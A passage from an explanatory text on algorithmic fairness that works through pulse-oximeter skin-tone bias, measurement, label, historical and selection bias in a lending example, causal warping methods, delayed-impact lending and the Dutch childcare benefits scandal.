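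The error usually makes patients with dark skin look healthier than they are. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites an earlier study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which 11.7 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients had a true oxygen saturation below 88 percent despite readings of 92 to 96 percent. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so such figures can't show how the error changes with skin tone.

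Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately included many with darker skin. A handheld spectrophotometer gave each patient's individual typology angle, which is high for light skin and negative for dark skin. Just before a routine arterial blood test, staff took readings from up to two fingertip oximeters on the same hand, which produced 11,018 pairs of readings and blood results. The study used five oximeter models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic.

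At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin (an angle of −44°) than for one with light skin (46°). That sounds harmless, but the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94 percent or less. When the true saturation was 92 percent or less, these were the shares of readings that stayed above 94:

| | Best device | Worst device |
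|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Dark skin | 7.6% | 62.2% |

Depending on the device, low oxygen went undetected 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin, while false alarms were less common for them.

The usual accuracy figure for oximeters barely registers such a shift. It is the root mean square error, which combines the systematic and the random error:

accuracy = √(bias² + noise²)

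If a hypothetical device's random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, its accuracy figure is 3.0 with no bias and 3.4 with an upward bias of 1.5 points. But for a patient with a true saturation of 92, that bias raises the chance of a reading above 94 from 25 to 43 percent. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in the accuracy figure across skin tones, because random error dominated it. All five devices also read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift brought the readings for dark skin closer to the truth. An average over all patients can therefore hide an error that matters most for the sickest patients.

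The size of the shift depends on the device, the skin tone and the saturation, and Martin and colleagues conclude that their results can't support one rule for correcting everyone's readings. The devices also tended to be worse at separating patients with low oxygen from the rest among people with darker skin, which suggests that a different threshold would not remove the whole disparity. The errors could be smaller at home than in this study, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation, which is known to worsen the effect of skin tone. The results also don't apply to the more sophisticated oximeters that hospitals use.

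An error in a feature can become an error in a label derived from it. Sleep clinics often count an interruption of breathing only if the patient's oxygen reading changes enough. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, in which oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20 percent fewer of the airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in white participants. A model trained on the resulting diagnoses would have label bias, even if it never used an oximeter reading as an input.

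### What regulators ask of oximeters

The current international standard requires readings from only ten people, sets no requirement on skin tone and relies only on the overall accuracy figure. The standards body is revising it. Britain's regulator expects devices to meet the standard but doesn't require this, and it doesn't approve devices itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but few manufacturers seem to have complied. According to an analysis reported in the trade magazine Sleep Review, only 25 percent of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

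In January 2025, the FDA issued stricter draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would test a device on at least 150 people, with 20 to 24 pairs of readings each, and assess skin tone both by eye against a colour scale and by the individual typology angle. They would also report how the device's bias varies with skin tone. For devices already on sale, manufacturers could submit new data, which the FDA aims to review within 30 days. The agency also proposed a public list of devices that had been through this review (Undark, 2025).

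Martin and colleagues think the limits may be too loose. At the saturations they studied, a device would pass if its bias varied by 1.5 points across 100° of the skin tone scale. That is at the upper end of the differences they observed, which were enough to leave many more cases of low oxygen unnoticed in patients with dark skin.

The draft isn't binding, and the agency has been slow to complete it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents under construction. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 final guidance was still only a second-tier priority for the following fiscal year. Meanwhile, companies continue to advertise the overall figure. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) describes a new sensor with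 an accuracy of 1.6 percent "across diverse skin tones". That is a good result, but a buyer would still need the bias at each skin tone to know how often the sensor misses low oxygen.

### When the mismeasured variable is a common cause

Some researchers use the term measurement bias for a different graph. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, consider an employer suspected of favouring applicants with certain political beliefs. Socio-economic status, Z, influences both an applicant's beliefs, A, and the employer's decision, Y. To isolate the effect of beliefs, an analyst should compare applicants of the same status, but has only their postcode, T:

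T ← Z → A → Y, with Z → Y

The mismeasured variable here is a common cause of the sensitive attribute and the outcome, and the sensitive attribute does not distort the record. What they call bias is the resulting error in the estimate of discrimination. Let β be the effect of Z on A, γ its effect on Y and λ its effect on T. If all relationships are linear and each variable has a variance of 1, the error is

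βγ(1 − λ²) / (1 − λ²β²)

In the original units, with σ² for each variable's variance, the formula becomes

σ_Z²βγ(σ_T² − σ_Z²λ²) / (σ_A²σ_T² − σ_Z⁴λ²β²)

The error is zero if the proxy is perfect (λ = 1) and βγ if the proxy is useless (λ = 0). When β and γ are both 0.5, leaving out socio-economic status altogether gives an error of 0.25. Using a postcode that correlates with status at 0.8 as the proxy reduces the error to 0.107, so a seemingly good proxy removes little more than half of the error.

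For variables with two values, Binkytė and colleagues derive a longer formula from the error rates of the proxy. It contains a slip. In the proof, the probabilities of T=0 and T=1 among people with A=1 and Y=1 add up to a quarter instead of one. An analyst can get the same quantity more safely in two steps. Let m be the probability that T is 0 when Z is 1, and f the probability that T is 1 when Z is 0. If these rates are the same whatever a person's A and Y, then

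P(a, y, Z=1) = (P(a, y, T=1) − f × P(a, y)) / (1 − m − f)

This method applies the label bias correction to a different variable. It recovers the joint distribution of A, Y and Z, which the analyst can use to estimate the effect of A among people with the same Z. The measurement bias is the estimate that uses T minus this estimate.

Binkytė and colleagues tested this kind of bias only on synthetic data, because none of the graphs available for the standard fairness datasets had the right structure. In the dataset with the largest error, the effect of the sensitive attribute looked smaller when they used the proxy instead of the true variable, so a poor proxy can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

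These formulas don't fit the lending graph, since having a stable job doesn't influence an applicant's sex. A similar calculation does. Suppose the record is X̃ = X − bA + noise, the outcome depends on X with weight γ, the true feature has the same distribution in both groups, and the noise is equally large in both. Let r be the share of the record's variance within each group that comes from X. A regression of the outcome on X̃ and A then gives A a coefficient of

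γ × r × b

although sex has no effect on repayment. In the music degree example, all three numbers are 1, so the coefficient is 1, which is exactly the amount that cancels the examiners' unfair marking. An auditor who read it as a real effect would conclude that women are the better students.

### Choosing a remedy

A better instrument is the best remedy, because it restores information about individuals. The bank could count parental leave as employment or ask to see a contract. For oximeters, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a pilot study of a prototype that uses lasers instead of light-emitting diodes. Its readings hardly differed by pigmentation, while ordinary devices overestimated oxygen saturation in people with dark skin, and the error grew as saturation fell. The prototype is for research use only, and a pilot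 study is not enough to establish that lasers remove the bias.

The bank has to check a new instrument against the truth in each group. The bank's old files contain only the old measure. If the men's old records are accurate and a stable job affects repayment equally for both sexes, the bank can learn the repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.4 from those records and apply them to everyone's new records.

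Combining several imperfect measures may work when no single measure is good enough. Suppose an employer's letter is right nine times out of ten about whether an applicant has a stable job, regardless of the applicant's sex or number of days worked. Of the 350 women with no stable job on record, 100 actually have one, and 90 of them will bring a favourable letter. So will 25 of the 250 who don't have one. Those 115 women repay at a rate of 82/115, or 0.71, so a bank with a threshold of 0.65 can now lend to them.

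The analyst should first test whether each indicator means the same thing in both groups, which statisticians call measurement invariance. The analyst can use the model that Boeschoten and colleagues used for health, with job stability as the latent variable. The analyst fits it to men and women together and checks whether allowing an indicator a shift or a different weight for women improves the fit. A different weight means that the same change in job stability moves the indicator by a different amount in each group.

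This works only if the analyst has good reason to trust at least one indicator in both groups. As with the health indicators, an error shared by every indicator would be hard to correct with the model. The employer's letter helps because its writer knows that the woman was on leave.

Correcting with estimated error rates comes last because it repairs the averages but doesn't identify the applicants whose records are wrong. It requires the bank to find out the true job status of a sample of applicants. A random sample of women without a recorded stable job is enough to estimate the 0.286 directly. With 100 of them, the standard error is about 0.045. Repayment rates with and without a stable job differ by only 0.4, so the standard error in the repayment estimate is about 0.018. This correction therefore shrinks the sampling error, whereas the division in the label bias correction magnifies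 it.

The sample should also show what the errors depend on. Suppose 120 of the 350 women took maternity leave, and all 100 women with unrecorded stable jobs are among them. The 120 who took leave repay at a rate of 88/120, or 0.73, and the other 230 at 0.4. If the bank based its correction on leave rather than sex, it could lend to the women whom the proxy misrepresents.

A bank with enough past loans to women may not need to estimate error rates. Its files will show that 180 of the 350 women repaid, and a model given both the recorded feature and sex will learn this repayment rate of 0.514, but it can't if someone deletes sex. If the bank has always rejected women without a recorded stable job, it has no repayment data on them and must audit their jobs or lend to some of them.

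## Deciding what to do about historical bias

Audits and better instruments can't correct historical bias. In its graph, A → X̃ → Ỹ, discrimination lowered the feature itself, and the outcome depends on the lowered feature. A bank that audits its files will find them accurate. It then has to decide whether to act on a correct forecast that reflects an injustice, and who should pay if it doesn't.

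American housing is a well-documented case of historical bias. From the 1930s into the 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages in white neighbourhoods but largely refused to insure them in Black ones, which kept many Black families from buying homes that later rose in value. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the median white family had $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family $44,900. Housing discrimination explains only part of that gap. Wealth affects whether a family can repay a loan, because savings can cover the payments after someone loses a job. A lender that considers savings is therefore partly considering the results of old housing policy.

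Dropping the affected feature rarely helps. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) imagines a loan applicant, Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. The lender stops using salary and lets an algorithm find other predictors, and it selects credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may well have damaged all of these too, through low pay and stress.

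### The same score with a different meaning

Suppose employers have denied women so many opportunities that only 150 of the 500 women in the lending example have stable jobs, compared with 250 of the 500 men. At the usual repayment rates of 0.8 for people with stable jobs and 0.4 for people without them, women repay with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for men.

In the FiND world, where sex has no effect on repayment, 250 women would have stable jobs. So 100 of the 350 women without one would have one there, and a woman in this position gets the score

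0.286 × 0.8 + 0.714 × 0.4 = 0.514

This is also the score she would get if the bank's proxy had missed 40 percent of women's stable jobs. Baumann and his co-authors warn that measurement bias and historical bias leave very similar patterns in the data but have quite different consequences for the choice of remedy. Here the calculation is identical and only the repayments differ:

| Women with no stable job on file | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
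|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 350 | 350 |
| Number who really have a stable job | 100 | 0 |
| Corrected score | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Repayments the score implies | 180 | 180 |
| Repayments the bank will receive | 180 | 140 |

Suppose the bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $100 on each default, so that it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5. With a score of 0.514, it lends to all 350 women and expects a profit of $1,000. Under historical bias, 140 repay and 210 default, so the bank loses $7,000. Its owners may absorb the loss or pass it on to other customers through higher charges. The 210 women who default are left with debts and damaged credit records.

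Men without stable jobs have the same real chance of repaying, 0.4, but the bank turns them away. Some of them may have been harmed by other injustices that the graph omits. The score rises for all 350 women, but only 100 of them would have had a stable job without the discrimination, and nothing in the file shows which 100.

At a threshold of 0.65, the adjustment gets none of the 350 women a loan, just like the measurement correction.

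### Carrying a person's rank into the other group

With a single yes-or-no feature, the adjustment takes one line of arithmetic, but real data have many features that influence one another. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) proposes a general adjustment method called warping. It assumes that a woman at a certain rank among women would have the same rank among everyone in the FiND world.

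Suppose sex and age both affect income. To warp one woman's income, the analyst does the following:

1. Fit two models that predict income from age, one on the women and one on the men.
2. Subtract the women's prediction from her income. If she earns $2,400 a month and the model predicts $2,000 for women of her age, the remainder is $400.
3. Rank that remainder among the women's. Suppose 80 percent of women have a remainder no higher than hers.
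4. Find the remainder at the same rank among the men, say $600.
5. Add it to the men's prediction for her age. If that is $2,500, her warped income is $3,100.

The analyst then moves along the graph and repeats this for every other feature that sex affects, and lastly for the label. When the men's model for a later variable uses income as an input, the analyst enters the woman's warped income. The men's data stay as they are. The analyst then trains an ordinary model on the combined data, without sex as an input. When a new woman applies, the analyst warps her features in the same way before entering them into the model.

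Bothmann and colleagues respond to the dispute over whether sex or race can be a cause by changing a woman's features rather than her sex. Their procedure still depends on the ranks. If employers had held back the most able women more than the rest, those women would rank higher in the FiND world than they do now, and the procedure would underestimate what they lost.

Yes-or-no features need extra care because they produce ties. In the lending example, following the steps exactly would give all 350 women without stable jobs the rank of 0.7. Only half of the men lack a stable job, so a man at that rank has one, and all 350 women would move into stable jobs. The analyst can avoid this by spreading the tied women evenly over the ranks from 0 to 0.7. The two sevenths of them ranked above 0.5 then get a stable job, which is the 0.286 used above. In the published method, differences in age break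 many of the ties.

### What the experiments found

Bothmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit data, so they could also generate the FiND world and compare the method's results with it. Sex and age affected the size of the loan, the applicant's savings and whether the applicant was a good risk. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained on 10,000 people and tested on 1,000. They also compared their method with fairadapt, an earlier one that preserves ranks too but uses a hypothetical change in the person's sex.

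| Average gap between men's and women's predictions | Before | After warping | After fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Graph with a missing arrow | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

With the correct graph, both methods closed the gap on average, but fairadapt's results varied about twice as much between runs. Warping also reproduced the ordering of individuals in the FiND world more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for fairadapt. The comparison somewhat favours warping, because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, while fairadapt learned the relationships with a general-purpose algorithm.

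In the second row, sex also affected the age at which people applied, but the analyst left this effect out of the graph. Warping then removed about four fifths of the gap, and in a real dataset nobody would know that the rest remained.

Bothmann and colleagues also applied the method to the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 borrowers. Every woman's prediction improved, and young women gained the most. For one 22-year-old with small savings, the predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The model's accuracy for women rose from 71 to 75 percent, but this is weak evidence that the model became better, because the 75 percent measures agreement with labels that the method had altered. Bothmann and colleagues make this comparison but warn that it doesn't show either model to be better, since each describes a different world.

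The results for the COMPAS data on reoffending are more puzzling. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues warped non-white defendants' number of prior offences, degree of charge and recorded reoffending to match those of white defendants. The predicted risk of non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, but it rose for 24 percent of them and fell for the other 76 percent. White defendants' predictions hardly changed on average.

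Some people's predicted risk changed a lot. For a 63-year-old non-white man, the method reduced the number of prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted risk dropped from 0.83 to 0.30. But the predicted risk for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences also dropped, from 0.94 to 0.53, even though the method had not changed her data. Her risk dropped because the model trained on warped data gave much less weight to prior offences. Each one raised the odds of reoffending by about 5 percent, down from 16 percent.

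That drop is suspect, and an analyst could easily check it by training a model on white defendants alone. If the warping worked perfectly, non-white defendants' data would follow the same pattern as white defendants' data, so the weight on prior offences should be the same in both models. If the two weights differ, the warping has blurred the link between past and future offences, and part of the change in predictions is an error. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and say that a real application would need a more complex graph, drawn with experts.

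The lower predictions may be closer to how often non-white people really offend, to the extent that police arrest them more readily for the same conduct. But they underestimate the real risk to the extent that poverty or poor schooling led to more offending. If a court releases more people because of those underestimates, the harm falls on future victims, whereas with unadjusted predictions it falls on the defendants held in jail.

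### When the link from feature to outcome changes

The score of 0.514 uses real-world repayment rates, so it depends on an assumption. Adriaensen and colleagues explicitly assume that the link from feature to outcome is the same with and without the discrimination. If this holds, a bank can train its model on the historical data as they are and only has to correct the features when someone applies, with the same mechanism it would use for measurement bias.

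The assumption fails if discrimination also affected who is behind each entry in the file. Women who got stable jobs despite prejudice may have had to be exceptionally reliable. The 100 women who would join them in the FiND world might then repay at a rate of 0.7 rather than 0.8, and the score for a woman without a stable job becomes

0.286 × 0.7 + 0.714 × 0.4 = 0.486

This is below the break-even point of 0.5, so a modest change in one assumption reverses the decision for all 350 women. The bank can check its own data for a warning sign. If women with stable jobs repay more often than men with stable jobs, employers have probably selected the women more strictly.

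The link could also change in the other direction. With better support in the FiND world, women without stable jobs might repay at a rate of 0.5, which would raise the score to 0.586. No file contains evidence for that figure, because it is about people in circumstances that don't exist.

When the link does differ, Adriaensen and colleagues suggest adding a step that converts unbiased labels into biased ones, as with label bias. The mathematics is simple, but the bank needs error rates for repayments that never took place, and it can't get them by checking a sample of loans.

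### Loans that hurt the people they are meant to help

A loan can harm a borrower who fails to repay it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model in which each loan changes the borrower's credit score. Write ρ for the probability of repayment, c₊ for the points gained by repaying and c₋ for the (negative) change after a default. The expected change is

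Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Their model assumes that people with the same score repay equally often whatever their group, as in the historical bias graph.

In the lending example, suppose a repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 50. On average, a woman with a stable job gains 30 points from a loan, and a woman without a stable job loses 10. If the bank lends only to the 150 women with stable jobs, the average score among all 500 women rises by 9 points. If it also lends to the other 350 because their adjusted score is 0.514, the average rises by only 2 points. If a default subtracts 70 points instead of 50, lending to all 500 women lowers the average by 7.6 points.

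Under measurement bias, the same policy helps. The 350 women actually repay with probability 0.514, so even with the 50-point penalty, lending to them raises the group's average gain from 9 points to 10. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude, more generally, that a bank that systematically underestimates a group lends to too few of its members, and that fairness constraints that push it to lend more are then more likely to help.

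Liu and colleagues tested two such constraints, demographic parity and equal true positive rates, rather than scores from a fairer world. They proved that either constraint can raise, maintain or lower the disadvantaged group's average score. Demographic parity is particularly risky for a small group, because a bank that must lend to both groups at the same rate loses less money by accepting bad borrowers in the small group than by refusing good ones in the large group. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score, provided that every loan it finds profitable also benefits the borrower on average. That condition is plausible when a default costs the bank the whole loan and a repayment earns it only interest.

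This is a serious objection to lending on FiND-world scores, but the model leaves out the harm of being refused, because it assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average. A woman who can't get a bank loan may have to borrow from a more expensive lender or turn down a job she needs a car to reach. If refusal harms her by the equivalent of more than 10 points, the loan is better for her even at a repayment probability of 0.4. Liu and colleagues show how to include this harm by subtracting the effect of refusal from the effect of the loan. To know both effects, the bank would have to follow rejected applicants too.

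### Who chooses the world

The FiND world also depends on choices that statistics cannot settle. Bothmann and colleagues usually raise women's data to the men's level, but they say lowering the men's data to the women's level, or moving both to a level in between, would be equally valid for removing the effect of sex. In their experiments, the choice mainly shifted everyone's predictions up or down.

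Such a shift can greatly change whom a bank with a fixed threshold approves. If the analyst lowers the men's data, 100 of the 250 men with stable jobs would lose them, leaving 150. A man with a stable job then gets a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The average score is 0.52 in both groups, but a bank with a threshold of 0.65 approves the 150 women with stable jobs and no men. If the analyst had used the men's level as the reference, the bank would have approved everyone with a stable job.

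*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects more broadly that nearly all ideals of this kind compare groups, so they don't address wrongs other than treating one group worse than another. If a lender charges men and women the same abusive fees, the FiND world for sex still contains those fees.

Defenders can reply that the unadjusted forecast is political too. A bank that uses 0.4 has decided that the effects of employers' discrimination may count against the women who suffered it. Bothmann and colleagues want society to make such decisions openly and outside machine learning, though this won't produce agreement. Society would settle which attributes to protect, what makes people equal for the task and how to treat them accordingly.

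### Compounding injustice

Hellman explains why a bank that never discriminated might still owe these women something. She argues that an actor compounds an injustice when it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby makes the harm worse. Her clearest case is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die during the policy, so the price is accurate, but the abuse now costs her money as well. Similarly, a lender that refuses Darnell because of his low salary adds to the harm employers did to him, and better data can't fix this because the data are already accurate.

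Hellman argues that compounding an injustice counts against an action, but that other reasons can outweigh this. She accepts that it may be decisive only for applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. A repayment probability of 0.4 is well below the bank's break-even point of 0.5, so the principle alone may not justify these loans.

Hellman also considers who should pay. An insurer could spread the cost by charging all its customers slightly more, but it would lose customers to competitors that didn't. A law that binds every insurer removes that problem, and she cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. The same reasoning suggests that all lenders in a market should share the cost of past discrimination, rather than leaving it to one conscientious bank.

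*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that Hellman's argument applies too broadly. It compares an algorithm that sends police to places with high recorded crime with one that processes video. Both direct officers to minority neighbourhoods, where past injustice has contributed to higher crime, so both compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet the video system seems more acceptable. Hellman could answer that compounding injustice is a reason against both systems, but that stronger reasons outweigh it in the case of video. That answer is consistent, but it means her principle can't explain why the video system seems more acceptable.

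On her account, the bank also needs good reason to think that injustice lowered women's job prospects, though she says it doesn't need certainty. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains, objects to severe patterns of unequal opportunity however they arose. A bank that accepts his view has grounds to act even if it can't establish why fewer women have stable jobs.

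Neither view requires the bank to believe that a woman's chance of repaying is 0.514. Hellman's principle concerns how the bank acts, so the bank can weigh it and still keep its honest forecast of 0.4. The principle may even count against some loans, since a bank that lends when it expects a default would add debt to the harm of a lost job.

### Changing the decision or the circumstances

The bank can therefore keep the prediction as it is and change the lending decision. It could openly accept women at a probability of 0.4 and record the expected loss of $7,000 as the price of the policy. It would make the same loans as with the adjusted score, but it would know the cost in advance and could ask a government or a charity to cover it. A guarantee that repays only the bank still leaves 210 women in default, so it should also cover some of their missed payments. Separate thresholds for men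 and women may face legal challenges.

Liu and colleagues propose choosing loans by their effect on borrowers. The bank sets a limit on how much profit it will give up, then approves the share of applicants that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. This helps people who would benefit from a loan but are unprofitable for the bank. If the bank requires a repayment probability of 0.65 and borrowers gain on average above 0.5, it would start lending to a woman with a probability of 0.6. It would still refuse a woman at 0.4, who would be better helped by something other than an ordinary loan.

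Sometimes the bank doesn't know that the figure is 0.4, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, and it may have few records of a group it long excluded. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* suggests lending more often where the model is most uncertain, and distinguishes this from affirmative action because the extra loans depend on uncertainty rather than group membership. The approach can reveal women whom the bank has underestimated. However, similar applicants may get different answers while the bank is learning, which could breach discrimination law. Once the bank has established that the probability really is 0.4, it has nothing more to learn about that figure from extra loans.

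Support can change the probability of repayment. If a training or placement scheme found stable jobs for the 100 women who would have had them without discrimination, and the usual repayment rates held for them, their expected repayments would rise from 40 to 80. The extra 40 are the repayments the bank doesn't receive when it lends on the adjusted score. However, the scheme has to reach those women, and someone has to pay for it.

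The FiND-world score could help direct such support. *Privilege Scores* (2025) compares each person's prediction in the real world with their prediction in a fair world. For a woman without a stable job, the difference is 0.4 − 0.514, or about −0.11, an estimate of how much discrimination has lowered her chances. That is a reasonable basis for offering her a training place or a grant, which she doesn't have to repay. A bank deciding on a loan should also look at her real-world prediction of 0.4, because she will have to repay the loan in the real world.

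## Checking the graph against the data

Each bias mechanism changes different parts of a dataset, so an analyst who has drawn a graph can work out what the data should look like and compare. Take three versions of the lending example in which nothing distorts the men's data. Clerks misrecord a quarter of women's repayments, or a proxy misses 40 percent of women's stable jobs, or employers have left only 150 of the 500 women with stable jobs. The bank's file on women then looks like this:

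| | Recorded with a stable job | Repayment rate with one | Repayment rate without one | Overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (same as men) | 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Label bias | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Measurement bias | 30% | 0.8 | 0.514 | 0.6 |
| Historical bias | 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Label bias shows up only in the repayment rates. Measurement bias lowers the recorded share of women with stable jobs but not their overall repayment rate, and it raises the repayment rate among women recorded as lacking a stable job. Historical bias lowers both the share and the overall rate but leaves the repayment rate within each job status unchanged.

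### Two graphs, one table

A bank that finds 30 percent, 0.8 and 0.4 in its file seems to have a case of historical bias. But this assumes that women who truly lack a stable job repay at 0.4, as men do. Suppose they repay at only 0.24, perhaps because they have less savings, and the proxy misses 40 percent of women's stable jobs. The 350 women recorded as lacking one are then 100 who have one and 250 who don't, and their repayment rate is

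(100 × 0.8 + 250 × 0.24) / 350 = 140 / 350 = 0.4

Measurement bias now gives exactly the same table as historical bias. Collecting more rows of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the two graphs imply the same probability for every combination of sex, recorded job status and repayment. The figure of 0.24 is also only one of many that would work, since any number of hidden stable jobs from 0 to 175 fits the file as long as the remaining women repay at a suitably low rate.

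The bank's forecast is the same under both graphs, since 140 of the 350 women will repay, but the remedy differs. Asking for a letter from the employer will identify 100 women who repay at a rate of 0.8 if the proxy is at fault, but none if employers are at fault.

An assumption about the unbiased world can decide between graphs that fit the data equally well. If women and men truly repay equally often overall, measurement bias alone can't produce an overall rate of 0.52. If they repay equally often given their true job status, measurement bias would raise the repayment rate for women recorded as lacking a stable job above 0.4. Either assumption rules out measurement bias here, but an analyst who believes that women face extra costs has no reason to make either assumption.

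### Selection bias as a rival explanation

A gap between groups can also arise because some people are missing from the file. Let K be 1 for people who are in the data and 0 for people who aren't. In the simplest graph of selection bias, the outcome and the sensitive attribute both affect K:

X → Y → K ← A

K is a collider, and every row of the data has K=1, so A and Y are dependent in the data.

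Binkytė and colleagues return to their example of an employer suspected of political discrimination, this time with data mainly from trade union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who got the job. Suppose the employer hires half of each group. Among liberals, 50 percent of those hired and 40 percent of those rejected join a union. Among conservatives, the figures are 20 percent and 10 percent. Then 56 percent of the liberals in the records have the job, compared with 67 percent of the conservatives, so the employer appears to discriminate against liberals even though it doesn't.

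Favier and colleagues derive the exact size of this distortion. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite. For people with the same features in group a,

odds in the data = δ × true odds, where δ = P(K=1 | Y=1, A=a) / P(K=1 | Y=0, A=a)

In the union example, δ is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for liberals and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for conservatives. If getting the job doubled the chance of joining in both groups, the odds would double in both and no gap would appear.

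In a lending version, suppose the bank deletes the records of customers who leave. Half of the women who repay move to another bank, while all the men and all the women who default stay.

| Women | Repaid | Defaulted | Repayment rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job, all borrowers | 200 | 50 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Stable job, in the file | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| No stable job, all borrowers | 100 | 150 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
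| No stable job, in the file | 50 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The odds halve in both rows. The share of women with a stable job also falls, from 50 percent to 43 percent (150 out of 350), because women with stable jobs repay more often and so disappear from the file more often.

Hinnefeld and colleagues tested how fairness metrics respond to this kind of bias in their data on sign-ups for a state agency's services. They kept 80 percent of the white people who were likely to sign up, 20 percent of the other white people and every Black person, so δ was 4 for white people and 1 for Black people. This sampling raised the white rate to about 82 percent in the version of the data where about 54 percent of each group was likely to sign up. Most of the six metrics changed about as much when people were missing as when labels were biased, so one could not tell from a metric alone which had caused the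 gap.

Favier and colleagues assume that features have no direct effect on who enters the data. If features do have such an effect, selection can look exactly like historical bias. Suppose half of all women have stable jobs, but only three in seven of those women apply to this bank, while all the women without stable jobs apply. In the bank's data, 30 percent of women will have stable jobs, and the repayment rates will be 0.8 and 0.4. The bank's forecasts are fine, but it would be wrong to blame local employers for the difference in jobs.

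### A correct model that looks unfair

Selection bias also distorts the yardstick. In the example of the deleted records, the correct model predicts 0.8 for everyone with a stable job and 0.4 for everyone else, and among all borrowers its predictions average 0.6 for both sexes. But the file contains 150 women with a stable job and 200 without one, so the average for women in the file is

(150 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.4) / 350 = 0.57

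The correct model therefore violates demographic parity on the bank's data, even though the groups are identical in the unbiased world. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection disproportionately removes favourable outcomes in only one group, such a gap remains however large the dataset is. The exception is a group whose features carry no information about the outcome.

Closing the gap makes the model worse. Adding about 0.03 to every woman's prediction would equalise the averages in the file, but it would raise the average among all 500 women to 0.63, so the bank would overestimate them. Label bias doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves everyone in the file with the right features, and the correct model's average prediction for women stays at 0.6.

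### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Favier and colleagues illustrate selection bias with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). From 2013 to 2019, the benefits office used a self-learning model to choose applications for staff to check by hand. Favier and colleagues write that the model learned from the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a register of suspected fraud that relied heavily on tips. If people reported foreign fraudsters more readily than Dutch ones, the register would overrepresent foreign fraudsters.

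The official record describes the training data differently. The Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch finance ministry, told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the first examples came mainly from applications that staff had already checked by hand. The office later added applications that the model had selected and some chosen at random. The parliamentary inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), also treats the model and the register as separate cases.

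Selection bias is still possible, depending on why staff checked those early applications. If they chose only by facts that the model also used, the error rates among people with the same facts would be right. If they followed tips or hunches, the rates could be badly wrong. Suppose 10 percent of applications from Dutch applicants and 10 percent of those from foreigners contain an error. Staff check 10 percent of the correct applications from each group, 20 percent of the incorrect ones from Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the incorrect ones from foreigners. Then 18 percent of the checked applications from Dutch applicants are incorrect, compared with 40 percent of those from foreigners.

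The labels may have been biased too. The ministry acknowledged that staff wrongly corrected a benefit when applicants didn't send documents or the office failed to register them properly. A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff wrote to 448 of the applicants for information. Of the 221 who did not reply or replied incompletely, only 71 received a reminder. If the office counted unanswered letters as incorrect applications, the model partly learned to predict who has trouble with official letters.

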